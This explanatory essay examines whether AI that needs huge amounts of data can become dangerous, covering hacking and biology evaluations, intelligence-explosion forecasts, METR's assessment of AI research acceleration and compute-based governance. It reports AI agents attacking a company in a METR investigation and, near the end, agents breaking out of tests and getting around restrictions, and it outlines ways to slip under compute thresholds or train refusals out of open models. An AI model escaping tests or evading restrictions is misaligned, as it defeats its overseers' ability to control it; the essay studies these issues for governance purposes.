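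The agents pooled their experience by sharing discoveries in writing, as people do, which required no change to their weights. The models in the test included GPT-5.6 Sol, which later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A model's failure in a difficult simulation is therefore weak evidence that many copies of it could not harm a real company.

METR's account has gaps. The investigators relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they lacked records of a small part of the activity. These problems create more doubt about why the agents attacked than about whether the attack happened.

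### Defenders who respond

A defender who notices an attack can disconnect machines, change passwords and look for the intruder, so the attacker no longer gets unlimited retries. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested this by adding AI defenders to simulated networks. Without them, AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time. With Claude Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker ended up with none of the 15 machines in one scenario. In another, the attacker took three times as long to break in and compromised 45% fewer machines.

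*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found that leading models were still far from reliable at carrying out whole attacks. They overlooked hidden weak points, struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in, and left warning signs when the target had defences. Astra has probably overcome some of these problems. But nobody has yet published a test of Astra against a skilled human security team, so its success at Zero Energy does not show that it could defeat one.

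AI has become dangerously good at hacking despite learning inefficiently. Many organisations have weak defences, and attackers can choose which to target. The Jakarta Post reports that separate attackers recently used AI against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Reed and LeCun make an exception for software, so AI's success at hacking does not refute their claims about other fields.

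The hacking tests also don't measure whether an AI could overpower organised human opposition. A government that lost control of its networks could isolate them, restore backups and continue some operations by telephone or on paper.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

A randomised trial in mid-2025 gave a less alarming result in biology. The researchers gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resembled parts of the work needed to produce a virus. One group could use AI models and the other could use only the internet. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) of the 76 without AI.

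The number of novices who completed the whole sequence differed by only one between the groups, so the trial found no sign that AI helped them do so. But so few people finished that, by a rough calculation, the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling their chances. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

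The trial measured how much AI helped beginners, not how skilled the AI was. A model might give excellent instructions to someone who then contaminates a sample, or miss a mistake that an expert at the bench would see. The models were also more than a year old by the end of 2026. AISI finds that leading models now far surpass people with doctorates on written biology questions, but cautions that such knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a doctoral-level researcher can give.

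Beginners can leave much more of the work to AI in hacking than in biology. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that agents have already made attacks feasible for people without much skill. An agent can type the commands, read the error messages and try again, whereas the chatbots in the biology trial needed a person to do the physical work and observe the results.

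That difference could shrink if AI systems could run automated laboratories, but many experiments would still take days, and a failed one may not show which step went wrong. Success at hacking is therefore poor evidence that an AI that needs huge amounts of data could learn laboratory work through the same kind of practice. The trial is not good evidence that such an AI would fail, because its models gave advice rather than learning from experiments.

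## Whether inefficient AI could invent efficient learning

The sceptical argument assumes that AI systems will keep needing huge amounts of data. That may change if they become good enough at AI research to find a more efficient way to learn. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says the laboratories plan to handle jobs full of unfamiliar problems by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve the problem of learning from less data. Human brains show that efficient learning is possible, and human researchers at companies such as Flapping Airplanes are already looking for a way to achieve it in AI.

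Much of the research on efficient learning suits an AI that needs huge amounts of data, because the work takes place on computers and gives measurable results. Suppose researchers train a model with a billion weights on 200 million words, about what a person hears and reads by adulthood, and measure how well it predicts new text. One pass through the data takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish one pass in 50 minutes and a hundred passes in three and a half days. With 10,000 chips, a company could test almost 3,000 learning methods a day, with a hundred passes each, without collecting any new text for training.

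The best of 3,000 noisy results will often be partly due to luck, and a method that outperforms others on a small model may do worse than them on a large one. Still, a failed experiment of this kind uses up only some chip time.

### Where Forethought expects delays

Forethought divides future progress into three phases. In the first, developers keep scaling up their models until AI matches human AI researchers, meaning a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human staff. In the second, a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own software faster and faster while the supply of chips grows slowly. In the third, AI learns the many jobs of the wider economy.

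A lack of data could considerably delay the first phase. AI can learn from plenty of code, but there are few records of how good researchers decide which experiments are worth running. If reinforcement learning keeps transferring poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens as they work.

Forethought expects the quantity of data to matter little during the explosion, because better software means getting the same ability from less data and computation, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. It expects more trouble from topics the data doesn't cover. Today's models understand the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, because people have written millions of tutorials, posts and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. A few papers might be enough for a human expert but not for a model that needs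 much more data, so AI could fall behind human researchers on techniques it had invented itself. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax.

AI could write the missing tutorials on a new technique. At 100 tokens a second each, 10,000 copies would produce ten billion tokens in under three hours. But the copies would not yet understand the technique well, and Forethought says that machine-written text often teaches models less than human text does. It expects developers to solve this with better machine-made data or more efficient training. Once models learn as efficiently as people, a few papers will be enough to teach them a new technique.

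Data quality causes a different delay. Developers have so far improved it by filtering out bad text, paying experts for demonstrations and turning existing software into practice tasks, all of which draw on skills people already have. Above what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, AI has to create better examples than any it has seen, for instance by thinking about a problem at length and then training on the result. Training on automatically checked problems can already do this in some fields, since it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Forethought also notes that data in many fields have been approaching the ceiling for some time. If progress in those fields has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

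Forethought concludes that these problems will delay the explosion but not stop it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length.

### Whether a constant handicap leaves acceleration intact

This conclusion depends on Forethought's argument that losing human data makes every later step harder by roughly the same factor. If each step would otherwise take less time than the one before, that remains true when every step takes 50% longer.

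The arithmetic is right, but only for a handicap of that form. The table assumes that, without a handicap, the first step would take 12 months and each later step would take 80% as long as the one before.

| Handicap | Step 1 (months) | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 | 14.4 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
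| Starts at 50% longer, then the multiplier grows by 30% a step | 18 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 25.6 |
| Every step needs three months of waiting for real-world results | 15 | 12.6 | 10.7 | 9.1 | 4.6 |

If the handicap grows, progress slows even though the AI researchers keep improving. If the wait is fixed, the steps get shorter but never take less than three months.

Which of these is realistic probably depends on the kind of research. Where a computer can check the result, AI can keep setting itself harder problems, and there is no obvious reason for the handicap to grow. But a computer can't check choices about which projects are worth pursuing in the same way. People can help grade those choices at first, but less so as AI's judgement overtakes theirs, and mistakes could then build up from one generation of AI to the next. The paradigm tax, by contrast, should shrink as learning becomes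 more efficient. Forethought's claim is therefore plausible for checkable work and much less certain for the rest.

Forethought thinks a shortage of computing power could block the explosion. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI's research labour grows in line with software efficiency, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2 the factor is 0.89, so progress accelerates. But some new methods only help in larger training runs. If progress is half as fast without such runs, r falls to 0.6 and the factor rises to 1.59, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

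A data shortage would have the same effect if it reduced the return on extra research, rather than multiplying the resources all research needs by a fixed factor. The first case resembles a learner with a small b, and the second resembles one with a large k.

### Networks transfer badly, learning methods transfer well

A method discovered on programming and mathematics problems might be useless for anything else. Forethought replies that people who raise this objection confuse a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can learn either game. Researchers developed the Transformer for text and later found it also worked for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunter-gatherers, and people now use it for theoretical physics.

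AI companies can also test whether a learning method transfers to new kinds of task, which evolution never did. Forethought suggests developing a method on some digital tasks, then trying it on very different ones, such as the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and government IT systems. A method that works on all of these would probably work on physical tasks too.

The distinction is sound, but the examples are all successes. AlphaZero's algorithm transfers between games that have exact simulators and clear winners, a narrow range of tasks. EfficientZero learned Atari games efficiently in 2021, yet five years later developers still train language models on trillions of tokens. An efficient method for one kind of task evidently doesn't guarantee one for others.

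Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human efficiency, but it also considers other possible breakthroughs: machine-made practice, entirely new approaches, and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from the text in front of it without any change to its weights. In-context learning already needs few examples, but Patel points out in *What I've been thinking about this weekend* that it takes a lot of memory. Meta's Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes for each token it is currently reading, about 35 million times as much as the 0.075 bits its weights store for each token of its training text. At that rate, two million tokens of experience on a job would take up 640 gigabytes for every copy of the model that had to remember them.

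### Information that nobody has collected

In his May 2026 essay, *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that skill in other fields would soon follow. He thinks an AI improving itself in a sealed data centre would get better at its tests without getting much better at anything else. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. His example is SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, where he says human maintainers would reject almost half of the answers that automatic graders accept.

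Reed applies the same objection to the search for efficient learning. Automated researchers could not tell which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. Forethought's digital tests are a partial answer because they vary widely and many have definite results, but they contain few opponents, customers or voters who react to what the learner does.

An efficient learner would also lack the data that Reed says AI companies don't have. For example, he doubts that any of them has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Suppose there are 1,000 equally plausible designs and each field trial gives one yes-or-no answer. Even the most efficient learner would need at least ten trials to reliably find the best design, because nine answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities. An inefficient learner might need 10,000 trials,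 so efficiency could eliminate nearly all of them, but some field trials would still be necessary.

Forethought agrees that AI would need real-world data after an intelligence explosion, but expects companies to collect it quickly. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of each job. That is ample for a learner as efficient as a person, but an AI that needs a thousand times as much data would learn only about as much as one person does in four months.

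Companies might refuse to share data that give them an advantage over competitors. Forethought expects many to agree to share them if the resulting AI works only for them. It guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

These estimates don't apply directly to overpowering human opponents. Training data for accounting could come from recording a thousand accountants, who do similar work every day, but nobody can record a thousand people resisting an AI takeover. An efficient learner would still have to find out how its opponents respond, though it might learn enough from a few encounters.

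### Patel's change of mind

Patel's June essay left open whether AI without human-level sample efficiency could solve the remaining research problems. In November, Patel (2026) answered in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that it probably could. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

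Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove things but shows little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains better models. Much past progress came from combining known ideas and trying them out. He says the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

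The researcher Cindy Wu replied that most of the difficulty is in turning a vague aim into a measure that AI can't cheat on. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, lists measures that he thinks would stay useful if methods change, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, or how quickly a model trained on nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. Such measures would detect more efficient learning directly, but developers could still undermine the video game measure by training models on similar games.

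Patel still thinks that data drive progress. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement in early training on text than better designs did. But most of the improvement in the data came from better filtering and machine-made text, neither of which requires expertise outside AI research. If so, AI that automates AI research could improve the data as well.

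This is a good reply for early training, but it doesn't cover the demonstrations by lawyers and consultants that he described in June, which depend on those experts' knowledge. Automated researchers could reduce the need for such demonstrations only by finding a more efficient learning method or getting the same information another way.

### How far automation has got

Patel reports that, by Anthropic's own rating, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This increase does not necessarily mean the company works faster. The best outside evidence about speed comes from METR, whose staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October.

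According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the factor was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and guesses that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of it.

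The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's best unreleased model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole could speed up much less. If AI made half of all the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the overall speed would rise by a factor of only 1.85. Even if AI made the first half instant, the overall speed would only double.

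The acceleration is probably real, but the index may overstate general progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability without lasting acceleration. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check all of this.

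In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Faster research also doesn't have to keep accelerating. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated in September that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons, including that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that returns diminish and that progress had not yet sped up. METR's later findings count against the last reason, but they don't refute the argument about diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also make that argument,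 saying that each advance in AI has required more research spending than the one before.

METR saw no evidence of a serious shortage of data or anything else that would stop further progress within 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding. But the published speed-up does not measure how many examples the models need. Anthropic could have doubled its pace by producing better training data faster, with no gain in sample efficiency. Anthropic's staff showed METR figures on improvements in data efficiency, which would be more relevant here than the index.

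### What would count as evidence

Forecasts differ widely. In his newsletter *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) gives a chance of over 60% that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo gives a chance of over 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%.

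Erdil also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Success at either would be hard to interpret without knowing how much practice the AI had. Learning to fold laundry from half a million hours of demonstrations would fit the view that developers are still broadening the training data, while learning it in an afternoon, without earlier practice on cloth, would be evidence of efficient learning.

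The clearest evidence for Forethought's view would be if AI, largely by itself, found a learning method that reached the usual performance with a thousandth of the data and also worked in fields that weren't used to test it during development. It would also support this view if developers bought fewer expert demonstrations while their models kept getting better at new jobs.

Reed's argument would be stronger if AI did most AI research and test scores rose quickly, but models were still bad at running businesses or negotiating until their developers had collected years of results from customers. It would be much weaker if a model did such work well within weeks of starting, in a field where its developer had no records of anyone doing it.

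Forethought's claim about a constant handicap will be harder to test at first. If two steps took 12 and 9.6 months, and the next took 14.4 months when human data ran out, the slowdown could mean either that acceleration had ended or that the handicap had just begun. Only the lengths of the next few steps would show which.

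## Whether the need for data and computing power makes AI easier to govern

Even if AI that needs huge amounts of data can become dangerous, governments may find it easier to control than AI that needs little. If a dangerous skill takes a huge training run, only organisations that can afford thousands of chips can produce it. The chips come from a few suppliers, and they need a large power supply and buildings that satellites can photograph, so outsiders might be able to see which organisations were trying.

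### Why chips are easier to control than data

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, gives four reasons why chips are easier to govern than data sets, which anyone can copy, or ideas, which can't be taken back once published. Large-scale training is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialised chips that use a great deal of power. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips because they are physical objects. Computing power is easy to measure and report. A few companies dominate key steps of chip production, such as design and the printing of circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

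The need for data matters here mainly because more data means more arithmetic. Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for every token (6ND), the training took

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Training the model took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is about ten weeks of work for 16,000 chips if each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the model could have learned as much from a hundredth of the text, 160 chips could have trained it in the same time, and they would fit in one room.

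### Thresholds for training runs

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* says that developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it. They may have to do so before training starts, because they reserve computing power for large runs in advance. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), developers can contest the presumption by showing that the model's abilities do not pose such a risk.

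California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Operations (6ND) | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |
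| The same model, if it needed a tenth of the data | 405 billion | 1.56 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3, the starting model for R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |

DeepSeek's model was trained with less than a tenth as much computation as Meta's, yet R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, was much better at mathematics. Training compute is therefore only a rough guide to ability, but a developer can calculate it before training, when there is no model to test.

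The EU's threshold also includes the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but not the computation a model uses to answer users. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that none imposes any obligation on running a model.

### Export controls and satellite pictures

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia says it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Beijing has contributed to this by telling technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad and pushing them to buy from domestic suppliers.

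Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, is still far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory for its chips as Huawei in 2026, and that this will fall to 11 times in 2028, while Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia an overall lead in computing power of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Export controls have not stopped China from building AI chips, but such a gap would limit how many large training runs its companies could do at once.

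Outsiders can also measure data centres without the owner's help. AI chips produce so much heat that most large sites have cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers count the fans in satellite pictures, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and calculate from that the power supply and the probable number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their formula gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document. About 80% of Epoch's estimates of a site's computing power supply should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

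Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest of the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers, with 1,246 megawatts for its computers and the computing power of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. The method also works in China, where Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

In December 2026, however, Epoch estimated that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are easier to miss. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs only about 12 megawatts and could reach the EU's threshold in a month. Some Amazon buildings house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Even when researchers know a site well, they may not know which company is renting it.

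A count of chips also doesn't show what the chips are doing. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per H100, Colossus 2 could in principle reach the EU's threshold in under five hours, and the Huawei site in under four days. An international agreement to limit training would therefore need more than satellite pictures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes such pictures as one verification method among several. Countries could declare their large sites and let inspectors compare the declarations with pictures, chip sales and records of what the chips computed. Chips could also contain devices that record or restrict their use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines how feasible these controls would be.

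### How dangerous skills could get under the thresholds

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of skill falls quickly. For example, training a program to identify the objects in pictures with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Cheaper chips and better algorithms both contributed. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms alone cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

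The table below shows what this would mean for a dangerous skill that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

| Yearly reduction | Falls below the EU threshold after | One H100 could train it in a year after |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 8.2 years |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.2 years |

The fastest rate almost certainly can't last, because after five years it would reduce the training to about five minutes on a single chip. But even at the slowest rate, a government that wanted to keep covering this skill would have to lower its threshold tenfold about every two years. Each reduction would cover more developers, many with harmless models. *The Closing Window* concludes that controls based on computing power would probably become unworkable if this continued.

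A developer can also make a model more capable in ways the threshold misses. *Beyond Training* lists four methods identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. If search can replace training for a dangerous skill, as it did in the board game Hex, someone who needs the skill only a few times could stay below a training threshold with little extra computing power.

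*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning and computation during use have become more important relative to the first stage of training. It defines leading AI by performance rather than compute, as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition would cover an efficient model that a compute threshold misses, but only after someone had trained it.

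Rules based on training compute can also miss fine-tuned models. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1%, so a group that trains the refusals out of an open model would be far below the limit. Distillation can also avoid most of the compute used to train the original model.

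Spreading a training run over many sites doesn't reduce the total computation, so a run above the legal threshold stays above it, but it is harder to detect. In 2024 the start-up Nous Research claimed it could train large networks over consumer internet connections. Clark (2024) thought this might be very important or not important at all. Prime Intellect's ten-billion-weight model, trained across three continents that year, took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. This is evidence that distributed training works, but not that anyone could hide a run as large as the leading companies' runs.

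### Four months from closed to open models

Training is the easiest stage for outsiders to see. Afterwards, the weights fit on a cheap disk, and a single rack of chips, too inconspicuous to spot by satellite, can run several hundred copies of the model. A developer can cut off customers who use a model hosted on the developer's computers, but it can't recall weights that it has released or that a thief has stolen.

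In 2026 the best open models were roughly four months behind the best closed ones. For hacking, AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months. If those gaps applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, people could download a model with similar hacking skills between January and April 2027. The average gap doesn't reliably predict the gap for any one model, especially one that improved so much on its predecessors. But a government that relies on the high cost of training should expect only months of protection after a dangerous skill first appears.

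Software companies can still use those months to find and repair faults with the stronger model before attackers have an equivalent. The extra time may help less in biology, where Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers may have a large advantage even if defenders have better models.

Running a very large number of copies of an AI still takes enough chips to be noticed. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models for users, with no current plans to train on them. Controls on chips could make it difficult to run millions of copies in secret, which might matter for an attempt to overpower a country, but they would do little against a criminal group that needs a few hundred copies.

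### Who gains when learning becomes more efficient

Better learning methods would seem to help small developers most, because they have the least data. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, argue that this is only partly right. They write a system's performance as f(d), where d is the amount of training data. One way to represent a more efficient method is

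new performance = f(a × d), with a greater than 1

If a is 10, every developer performs as if it had ten times as much data. Tucker and colleagues use "access effect" for the fall in the data needed to reach a given performance, and "performance effect" for the improvement each developer gets from the data it already has.

Suppose a system's error rate is 10/d. A small developer with 1,000 examples has an error rate of 1%, and a large one with 100,000 has 0.01%. The new method cuts these rates to 0.1% and 0.001%. The large developer gains far more for work that requires long runs without mistakes, even though the difference between the error rates shrinks from 0.99 to 0.099 percentage points. Its system now completes an average of 99,999 tasks before its first error, up from 9,999, while the small developer's completes 999, up from 99.

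Large companies can also apply an improvement across more products and customers. If they alone make a product reliable enough to use, as might happen with self-driving cars, efficiency could even make an industry more concentrated.

The effect on misuse is just as hard to predict. Tucker and colleagues point out that fake videos of real people would be a much smaller problem if each one needed thousands of hours of footage, but one system needed only 32 frames. More efficient learning would also improve defences, such as programs that find faults in software before its release. Human supervision could take less work, because a system could learn what people approve of from fewer judgements. But developers who need less data may collect less varied data, and their systems may fail more often in unusual situations.

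Pilz and colleagues describe the same two effects for training compute. As training becomes cheaper, more people can build models with last year's skills, while the largest investors can build models with new ones. Dangerous skills should therefore appear first in the models of a few large companies, so overseeing those companies covers the most severe risks "at least for a time".

This conclusion depends on the largest models being the most dangerous. If a certain level of AI skill is enough to cause a disaster, a small group becomes dangerous once its AI reaches that level, however far ahead the leading companies are. Their lead then helps only if they use it to build defences. Pilz and colleagues also assume that computing power largely determines ability and that everyone has enough data. A shortage of data in a particular field might delay small groups even after they could afford the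 computation.

### A learner that could fit on a gaming computer

Steven Byrnes expects the next major kind of AI to fall outside nearly all of these controls. He doubts that language models will ever be able to build a large company without human help, and thinks researchers will instead discover a learning method similar to the human brain's. He guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could train such a system from scratch and run it at human speed and ability.

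Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. Much of it consists of a similar circuit repeated many times, and its learning method has to fit into the small human genome. He concludes that a fairly simple learning method must be possible. He also thinks that once such a method produced anything impressive, researchers would need at most about 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could then afford to train a superintelligent system.

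A rough calculation shows why this matters for thresholds. Estimates of the brain's computing speed vary enormously, but a common one is 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, 20 years of learning takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, or 6% of the EU threshold. Fifty H100 chips could perform that many operations in a year.

*Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* explains Byrnes's hardware estimates. One reader objects that a gaming chip couldn't read its memory fast enough. A model with as many connections as the brain would have to read about 100 terabytes a second, and a top gaming chip of the time could read only one, so the reader estimates that it would take about 100 chips. Byrnes apparently thinks the brain stores much less information than this implies. But the dispute hardly affects his point about regulation, since 100 gaming chips use about 45 kilowatts and no satellite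 survey would find them.

The weakest part of the scenario is the assumption that someone will discover the method. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for generations without building a simulation that can do what it does. Language models' successes in mathematics and hacking have also made it less clear that dangerous skills require a different method. Still, those successes don't show that an efficient method is impossible, and AI systems may help researchers find one.

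If researchers found methods that need far less data and computing power, sceptics would lose their reason to expect AI to stay harmless, and governments would lose their best means of controlling it. Byrnes thinks that knowing the locations of large data centres would then help only slightly. The early research might consist of small, openly published experiments, which governments would find very hard to restrict. A strict limit on training compute could even encourage this research, because developers would have more to gain from methods that use less compute.

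In a less worrying version, suggested by Pilz and colleagues' argument, a large company finds the method first by running thousands of experiments on its chips. Regulators who already supervised that company might learn of the discovery before it spread. This would help only if the company or the government kept the method secret, but a learning method may be easier to leak than a terabyte of weights.

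### Seeing a training run and stopping it

Governments could easily identify the main developers of the data-hungry systems of 2026, but they made limited use of that knowledge. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September it again paused training of its most capable models. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The companies announced these pauses themselves, after their agents had broken out of tests or got around restrictions. There are no public reports that a compute threshold or satellite image led to any of the pauses.

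On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, which were already publicly known to be training large models, so the accord's lack of legal force can't be due to ignorance about who was training them.
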